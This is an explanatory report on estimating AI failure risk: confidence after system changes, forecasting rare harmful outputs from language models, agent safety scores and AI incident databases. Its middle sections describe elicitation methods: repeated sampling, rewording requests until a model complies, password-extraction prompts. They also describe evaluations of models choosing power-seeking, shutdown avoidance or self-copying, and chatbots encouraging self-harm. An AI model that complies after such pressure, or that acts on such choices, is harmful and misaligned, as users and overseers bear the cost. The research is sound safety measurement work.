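An international safety standard, IEC 61508, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, understand the objection that this is too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so evidence from before the change is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

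The answer depends on the reason for thinking that the new version is at least as good. If C leaves its agent unchanged and adds an independent program that can only stop dangerous payments, the new system should make such payments only on tasks where the old one did, so C can be nearly certain that the change hasn't made them more likely. Fixing a known fault justifies less confidence, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. An entirely new system built with better methods may still be worse than the old one, even though better methods produce better systems on average, and a new language model resembles this case.

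Littlewood and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, a method based on least favourable priors, to calculate what an assessor can conclude from such confidence. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected probability of failure could be as high as 11%, because these beliefs leave room for an 11% chance that it fails on every demand. After 1,000 tests without failure, that maximum drops to 0.104%.

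The worst-case figure can never drop below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor hasn't claimed that the old system is any better than that, or that the new one is better than the old. The limit disappears if the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults. With that assumption, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst-case figure to 0.0037%. The assumption may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

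Even an assessor who is certain that a new system improves on the old one can be too optimistic about it. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it isn't conservative to use the probabilities for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one and then update them with test results. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 clean tests is about 2.6 in 100,000, while this method gives about 0.9 in 100,000. The method can be too optimistic because the improvement may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which clean tests take much longer to rule out.

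Salako and colleagues give a driving example with a target of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than the target and wants to be 95% confident that it meets the target. With no earlier evidence, the vehicle must drive 75.5 million miles without a fatality. Now suppose that it has already driven in another city, and that the assessor is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for it. The mathematics is the same for a new version on the same roads. Their formula then gives these requirements:

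| Fatality-free miles before the change | Fatality-free miles needed after it |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion |

Clean miles driven before the change at first strengthen the case for the vehicle's safety, then appear to weaken it. After 100 billion of them, the vehicle was almost certainly safer before the change than the assessor had hoped. But the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that a vehicle that safe before the change always narrowly misses the target afterwards. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this as absurd. They suggest rechecking whether the evidence supports a further belief that would rule it out. If it doesn't, the unwelcome result may have to stand. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini,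 2022) extends the approach to vehicles that keep changing.

Such arguments can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when the software stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, for which engineers reused part of Ariane 4's guidance system in the mistaken belief that the new environment was no more demanding. Developers can reduce their dependence on such beliefs by introducing a new version gradually. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose limiting a new vehicle's use at first and expanding it as safe operation accumulates. This keeps the early risk small while the new version builds its own record.

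### After the worst incident has been fixed

Suppose B's $10 million loss happened because the agent paid one invoice repeatedly, and B has since made that impossible. The old maximum now describes a system that no longer exists. It also isn't an upper limit on the current agent's losses, because another fault might cause a larger one.

Deleting the loss from the record would also be misleading. With the same threshold, the Hill estimate of B's tail shape would fall from 1.77 to 1.44. Deleting the worst loss after every repair would eventually leave a record of only the losses whose causes hadn't been repaired, and the largest would always be missing.

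How much the repair helps depends on what other faults remain. If 20 equally common faults cause B's incidents and each can produce a loss of any size, removing one lowers the expected number of incidents in the next 100 million tasks from 100 to 95, and the chance of another loss above $10 million falls only from 63% to 62%. But if repeated payment was the only way for the agent to lose that much, the repair removes nearly all of the risk. B's engineers can't tell from the size of the loss which case is closer to the truth, so they would need to examine how the agent fails.

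A quiet year after the repair is weak evidence that it worked. If year ten contained the worst incident so far, year eleven has a 10/11 chance of being milder even if B repaired nothing and exposure stayed the same. Restarting the count after the repair would also overlook the possibility that the fault undermined assumptions behind the new assessment, as Salako and colleagues warn. B's loss should therefore stay in the old version's record, with a note of the repair, and count as evidence about how well B's earlier safety checks worked.

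### How long a quiet period must last

There have been relatively few large wars between states since 1945, and researchers have argued for years over this period, which historians call the long peace. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether it reflects a real change or an ordinary lull in a process that varies widely but is otherwise stable. He fitted stationary models to the wars between 1823 and 2003 and found no clear evidence that the likelihood of a large war had changed.

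The record-breaking calculation shows why a lull is hard to interpret. If nothing had changed since 1823, a war that ended in 1945 as the worst so far would have about a two-in-three chance of still being the worst in 2003. Clauset's models use the size and timing of every war, but they also require a long wait. Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think* quotes his conclusion that the peace would have to last at least another 100 years before it was statistically unusual. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and added that a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, reports Cirillo and Taleb's harsher view that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically, because the gaps between wars are long.

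Other statisticians interpret the same wars differently. A University of Oslo blog post points out that Clauset only failed to reject the hypothesis of no change, which is weaker than showing that nothing changed. With only 95 wars and a heavy tail, a test could easily miss a real decline. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) acknowledges that opposing trends may have hidden a real change. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Spagat and Pinker objected that nobody should conclude that violence has stayed the same without explicitly comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War.

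In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen modelled battle deaths in all 95 wars instead of only the extreme tail, and found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. The date is far from certain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also gives 1950 as the best estimate from battle deaths, but lists 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates. Studies with a broader sample of wars have also found possible changes around 1950, but *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other possible dates.

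The two readings are partly compatible. Moderate wars are more numerous than huge ones, so a change in the whole distribution is easier to detect than a change in the tail. But, as with nuclear accidents after 1980, a decline in the typical event doesn't show that a very large one has become less likely. The evidence from Nygård and colleagues is therefore stronger support for the view that wars have changed than for the view that the worst possible war has become unlikely.

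If an AI agent completes 100 million tasks a month and has averaged one severe incident a month, three months without one would be unusual enough to suggest an improvement. But if its developer changes the model, the permissions or the safeguards every few weeks, those three months cover several different systems, and none of them has run long enough without an incident to suggest that it is safer.

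## Experiments that forecast a model's worst behaviour

A developer that changes its system every few weeks can still test each version before release, but an evaluation usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while users of the most popular models send billions a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million queries will probably not appear in the evaluation but will occur about a hundred times in every billion queries. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast such failures from queries on which the model behaved well.

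### A score for queries that haven't failed

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces a particular kind of harmful output.

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. If none of 1,000 queries produces a harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The elicitation probabilities of the same queries contain more information, because the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

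Researchers can estimate an elicitation probability by asking the query many times and counting the harmful answers, which is slow when those answers are rare. They can also choose one harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model produces it exactly. This calculation takes a single run, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but it leaves out every other phrasing of the same answer.

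These experiments measure how likely a harmful answer is, not how much harm it would do. A query with a 90% chance of producing an insult scores higher than one with a 1% chance of producing usable instructions for a weapon. Their "tail" consists of the queries most likely to cause a failure, so its shape doesn't show whether the losses from an AI agent have a heavy tail.

### Three measures of risk

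Suppose a model receives *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of the *n* probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

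These can differ greatly. The table compares two imaginary deployments of 100,000 queries each.

| | Every query has a 1-in-100,000 probability | One query has a 63% probability, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

Blocking a single query would remove all the risk in the right-hand column and almost none in the middle one. The pattern in the middle column is plausible, since Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high probability.

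The worst-query risk is a sample maximum, so like the largest loss in B's record, it tends to rise with the number of queries.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

To forecast the rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*, but it has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can't lead to an impossible probability above 1. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that, among the highest scores,

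log S(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S equal to 1/*n* then gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability and use as the forecast of the worst-query risk among *n* queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. In the example below, the factor is 0.6, and the first two rows come from an evaluation of 1,000 queries.

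| How rare the query is | −log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23.0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 8.3 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 3.0 | 5% |

The model looks very safe on all 1,000 queries, but the line predicts that one query in a million will produce the harmful output at least 5% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the factor were 0.7 from the second row onwards, the probability for one query in 100,000 would be about 0.1% instead of 0.7%.

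A straight line corresponds to an exponential tail (ξ = 0) in extreme-value theory, with scores in place of losses. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error tends to fall along a power law as developers train it for longer. Searching more queries for the one most likely to elicit a harmful output is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but only experiments can show whether real scores follow one.

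### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each query was designed to elicit a particular sentence with harmful information. They calculated the probability of that sentence for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the two base models underlying them. They then divided the queries at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set.

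For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
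| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The line also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average of more than three orders of magnitude. Increasing the evaluation from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by 0.68 and the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

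The probability of one exact sentence is an artificial target, so Jones and colleagues also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17. When no evaluation query had a probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted that one would 75% of the time. This test was easier in one respect, because the deployment sets contained at most 10,000 queries.

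The method also worked in cases that didn't involve deliberate misuse. The researchers wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method, but the two were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

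In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployment was at most 5,000 times as large as the evaluation. Real attackers adapt their queries to the model, and a deployment of a billion queries would be a million times as large as an evaluation of 1,000.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A query that a developer has already tested can still cause a failure later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, without special wording to get around the models' safeguards. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers with normal randomness and used another model to judge which were harmful.

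| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, went from one request with a harmful answer to 56 (17.9%). A judge that makes occasional mistakes could produce a similar rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But Olmo's result is evidence against this explanation, because a judge that was equally error-prone for every model could be wrong at most about once in 50,000 answers, far too rarely to produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge might still misread one model's style more often than another's, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

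The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score for greedy answers. According to Angell and colleagues, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

Such a change can happen without any error in measurement. Suppose model X has a 50% chance of answering harmfully on 5% of requests, model Y has a 0.1% chance on 60% of requests, and neither ever does so on the rest. With one sample per request, X gives harmful answers to about 2.5% of requests and Y to 0.06%. With 10,000 samples per request, X gives at least one harmful answer to 5% of requests and Y to 60%. X is riskier when people ask once, but Y will eventually comply with far more of the requests from someone who keeps trying. A comparison between developers therefore needs to state how many attempts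 it allows.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every request. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

This made it practical to study small changes in wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each while keeping the meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. More than 25 rewordings might have produced an even higher estimate. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the estimate would be low for the same request in other words.

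Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. They used the same formula as for the largest of *n* losses, F(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where F(*x*) is now the share of queries with a probability of *x* or less. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. The test therefore shows that the method works for new versions of familiar requests, but not how well it works for new kinds of request.

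### Three sources of forecast error

Importance sampling makes a model fail often during testing, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. They therefore study the line through the highest scores and explain why it can miss. For the highest score in the deployment set, they show that

forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing inputs.

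The noise term exists even when the true tail is straight, because the ten highest scores in an evaluation depend partly on luck. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. The noise also tends to make the forecast too high, because fitting the line assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but on average that score lies deeper in the tail. In the example with the factor of 0.6, the typical forecast for 10,000 queries would be roughly three times the highest probability that testers would find.

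The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores climb more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, and too low if they climb faster.

The missing-input term appears when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works unusually well. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line through them can't predict what the trick will do. Such queries resemble the dragon-kings that some researchers see among nuclear accidents, because they don't follow the pattern of ordinary cases.

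An evaluation can resemble deployment overall and still give a poor forecast of the model's worst behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions of scores can be almost identical by two common measures of difference while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. This can happen because a group of queries too rare to affect either measure can still contain the worst one.

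They also tested what happens when evaluation and deployment queries differ. In a "password game", they instructed a small model never to reveal a password and sent it prompts designed to extract the password. When the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the typical forecast of the worst leak probability was wrong by a factor of about 57. When the evaluation contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment only the other kinds, the factor rose to about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

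### Eleven models and real prompts

The password game is artificial, so Schwarzer and Niekum also used 85,601 toxic prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. Their score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For eleven models of very different sizes, they made forecasts from 44 randomly selected prompts, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new selections.

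For each of the eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At the size where a model's forecast was least accurate, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. In order of increasing model size, the factors were 55, 5, 34, 160 and 246 for the Gemma 3 models and 8, 46, 26, 26, 28 and 19 for the Qwen3 models.

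These factors are not a fair estimate of the method's usual error. An evaluation of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest one Jones and colleagues used for their main results. Choosing the worst deployment size for each model also makes the errors look larger, and the first word of a reply is a poor measure of harm.

With more data, forecasts can go from too low to too high. In a separate analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated a similar offensive-word score for one of the Qwen3 models, always with ten times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Forecasts of most of the other quantities they examined, such as the length of replies, were also too high on average. They think this is because many scores level off near an upper limit, while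 the line continues to rise.

The 2025 paper's central claim, that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, still holds for the conditions in which Jones and colleagues tested it. They wrote all the queries on a topic with the same instructions and divided them at random, so the evaluation was unlikely to lack an important kind of query. Under those conditions, the line was clearly better than the log-normal method and usually gave the right order of magnitude.

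But the later results show that forecasts are not this accurate for all language models. They also make the low share of underestimates less reassuring. The noise term pushes forecasts upwards for every model, which may account for much of the 34%, but curvature or missing inputs can outweigh this effect. A developer can't assume its own forecast is cautious unless it has checked similar forecasts against much larger sets of realistic queries.

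Comparisons between developers are even harder. If the forecast is five times too low for one model and 50 times too low for another, their actual worst-query risks differ tenfold even when their forecasts are the same. The model with the lower forecast could easily be more likely to fail.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Because curvature and missing inputs depend on how the model responds, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

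They tested this in the password game and in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent must reach a goal without entering traps. The gridworld score is the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result, so it measures the size of a loss as well as its likelihood. In both settings, the riskiest tasks were usually absent from the evaluation set. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast itself, based on its errors during training.

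| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, with correction | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training to reduce forecast error | About 60 | 14 |
| Training to reduce forecast error, with correction | About 75 | 52 |

In the password game, training to reduce forecast error cut the typical error from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. It also made the worst leak about as unlikely as ordinary safety training did. In the gridworld, this training showed an advantage over ordinary training only after correction.

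A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, because the worst case is predictable when the model fails on nearly everything. This happened in an early version of the password experiment, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any direct push to raise an individual query's risk score in their main method. A developer that advertised an accurate forecast would also need to publish the risk.

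Their first attempt on the toxic prompts failed differently. The forecasts improved, but the models mostly produced asterisks instead of usable replies, so the researchers don't count these runs as evidence. A gentler version limits how much training can alter the scores. It made the squared error 3.2 times smaller and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

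Training against a score can also make the score less informative. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one group of models. The password appeared in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards. This is good evidence that these models hadn't learned to delay the leak, although the same check might fail for more complicated harms. The researchers tested only the kinds of task they had used in training, and the method can't prepare a model for kinds of query that its developer didn't think to include.

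### Keeping safety out of an average score

A forecast of how often an agent will misbehave still leaves out how bad the misbehaviour will be. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include both in their tests of agents. They judge whether an agent broke a rule during each task, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If a task involves several violations, only the most severe one counts. The safety score is

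1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

Rabanser and colleagues also score agents for consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict their own failures. They average these three scores into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out because violations are "a *tail phenomenon*", which an average would hide. For example, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, including safety would give an overall score of 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an otherwise identical agent that never broke a rule. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores elsewhere can't offset.

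This is a sensible way to keep rare failures from being averaged away, but the safety score is still an average. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the agent with high-severity violations in 1%. As with other severity ranks, the tie depends on the numbers chosen for the levels, and the top level could cover both deleting one customer's records and deleting an entire company's database. A developer could preserve some of this information by publishing the number of violations at each level and a description of the worst one.

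## How incident definitions change the worst case

Researchers who test an agent decide in advance what counts as a violation. Once people are using the agent, whoever keeps the incident record decides what counts. Record keepers use different definitions, so a developer's worst incident can differ from one record to another even when the underlying events are the same.

### Three public records

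The AI Incident Database counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause, and the editors don't rule on whether every allegation is true. When someone submits a report, such as a news article, the editors either add it to an existing incident or create a new one. The database held just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues reviewed it in 2024, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* now counts 1,600.

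The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second record, which separates incidents from hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that involves harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. A near miss, which counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database, would therefore normally be a hazard in the OECD monitor.

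Both records rely mainly on news reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, such records contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that build up slowly or spread across many people. A slow harm could therefore be missing from both records even if it were the largest.

Neither definition measures how severe a harm is. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity ratings to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

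### How far the raters agree

For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

When nearly all the ratings are 1, the experts can agree most of the time and still have a low kappa, because they would agree almost as often by chance. But kappa then depends mainly on the few other ratings, which also determine the maximum.

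Several of the eight language models that MIT tested agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for cheap, large-scale classification, but that level of agreement is a weak standard for identifying the worst incident. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 classified them consistently 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

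A few wrong ratings have the most effect at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Only 10 of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues took from the tracker were rated 5 for direct financial harm. A model that wrongly gave a 5 to seven incidents in every thousand would produce about ten such ratings if no incident deserved one. We don't know the model's error rate at that level, because a sample of ten incidents is far too small to measure it. It is worth reading the reports behind a top-rated incident before quoting it.

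Agreement between labellers can also look higher than it is. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI incidents built from news, reports a kappa of 0.74 between experts who labelled incidents by risk level, cause and type. The experts started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have made their answers more alike. The model that then labelled the whole dataset matched the experts' risk level in only 54% of test cases.

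### Near misses and tests

In the AI Incident Database, a near miss counts as a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor count a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects the fault and shuts itself down. The rule makes sense for a database of failures, but it complicates comparisons between developers. If two developers' robots malfunction equally often, the developer whose customers have to intervene will have more recorded incidents.

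Near misses add to the number of incidents under any scale, but they change the maximum severity only if raters consider what could have happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe an incident at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 but the potential harm at level 4 or 5. The incident could therefore be the worst in a record that rates potential harm, even if it would be ordinary when rated by actual harm.

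Readers can't always remove near misses afterwards. In one set of classifications on the AI Incident Database website, 41 incidents involved harm and 15 were near misses, but the other 44 were unclear.

Safety tests raise a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 described safety tests. The chatbot's answers were real, but no vulnerable person had received them. If such tests count, a product that attracts more outside testing will appear more dangerous.

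### One incident or several

Suppose a single fault in an agent causes losses of $3 million, $4 million and $5 million at three customers, and an unrelated error costs a fourth customer $8 million. If the record keeper counts the three linked losses as one incident, the worst incident is a $12 million loss rather than an $8 million one.

| | Linked losses separate | Linked losses merged | Merged entry and its parts both listed |
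|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Largest incident | $8 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Average | $5 million | $10 million | $6.4 million |
| Total | $20 million | $20 million | $32 million |

Merging raises the largest incident by half and makes the shared fault, rather than the unrelated error, the cause of the worst incident. The total harm stays the same except in the last column, which counts $12 million twice. This can happen in practice because Atherton and McGregor allow an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for its parts when both are useful. Anyone who adds up entries has to remove the overlap first.

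The right choice depends on who is asking. An insurer that covers the developer would have to pay for all three linked losses at once, so it needs the figure of $12 million. A customer who wants to know how much one firm could lose needs the separate losses. For statistical forecasts, merging is usually safer, because most methods assume independent incidents. (If 3, 4 and 5 were ranks instead of amounts, someone would have to rate the combined event afresh.)

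Real entries vary widely in what they combine. In the search for harmful chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two people, while the 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual cases and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is sixfold if we count entries and at least 5,000-fold if we count harms. Neither figure is a good estimate of the real growth. The larger one depends mostly on what companies and professional bodies chose to publish that year.

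Automated merging can be even more sensitive to the rule. Zhang and colleagues used a model to predict which pairs of news reports described the same incident. Their first rule grouped reports A and C whenever both matched report B. A few wrong matches then linked unrelated incidents into long chains, and one cluster grew to more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a cluster to match every other. Under this stricter rule, 264,776 reports formed 54,386 incidents, and the largest had 151 reports.

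Even that maximum of 151 reports may partly reflect the method. Zhang and colleagues ran two searches for each report, and each search returned at most 150 candidates for matching. The largest cluster equals one report plus 150 others, so the search limit may have cut off the most widely covered incident. The strict rule also tends to split incidents, producing 476 clusters in a test on 351 known incidents.

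About 30% of the incidents in RiskNet have only one report, and the average is 4.87. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident and got an exponent of about 2.53. If this is the exponent of the probability density, as is common, it corresponds to an α of about 1.53. The exponent describes how unevenly the press covers AI incidents. It isn't a tail exponent for harm, because a chatbot's offensive remark can generate more articles than a large loss that a company settles quietly.

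### Which harms get a rating

Which incident is worst also depends on which kinds of harm the raters look for. Among the first three incidents in the MIT tracker's data, one involving airline passengers and crew scores highest for direct physical harm, with a 4, while one involving warehouse workers has a 2 and one involving children has a 1. For malicious content, the incident involving children scores highest, with a 3, and the other two each have a 1.

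The tracker lets readers sort incidents by their highest rating for any kind of harm. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a serious incident, but the highest rating can only stay the same or rise as the tracker adds more kinds of harm. One MIT page describes 13 categories instead of ten. Comparing the highest ratings from two versions of such a scale requires checking that both cover the same harms.

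A severity scale can also underrate harms that don't fit its categories. Gomez and colleagues applied a quantified severity scale to two documented cases. In one, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The other concerned psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither case reached level 4 in any category, because the descriptions of the levels didn't properly cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these into a higher overall rating.

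### The Lorenz-zonoid study

Giudici and colleagues looked for a way to prioritize the ten kinds of harm without treating ranks as amounts. Their data come from the tracker's export of 10 June 2026 and include direct, indirect and inferred ratings for every incident and every kind of harm, 44,940 in all.

Each kind of harm received a score, equal to the area under a curve that plots the share of incidents at or below each severity level against that level's position on the scale. For direct harm, malicious content had the highest score, 0.359, and environmental harm the lowest, 0.250.

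The score is meant to avoid assuming equal distances between levels, but the positions on the plot are equally spaced. If straight lines join the points, the area for the six levels from 0 to 5 is exactly

(average rating + ½) / 6.

A score of 0.359 then corresponds to an average rating of 1.65, and a score of 0.250 to an average of 1.00. The score is therefore an average of ranks in another form, and Stevens thought researchers should not average ranks.

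Giudici and colleagues' main method avoids this by using only the number of incidents at each severity level. It uses a Lorenz zonoid to measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive levels, taking the direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. A Lorenz curve shows how unevenly people share something, such as income, and the Gini index summarises the unevenness in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once.

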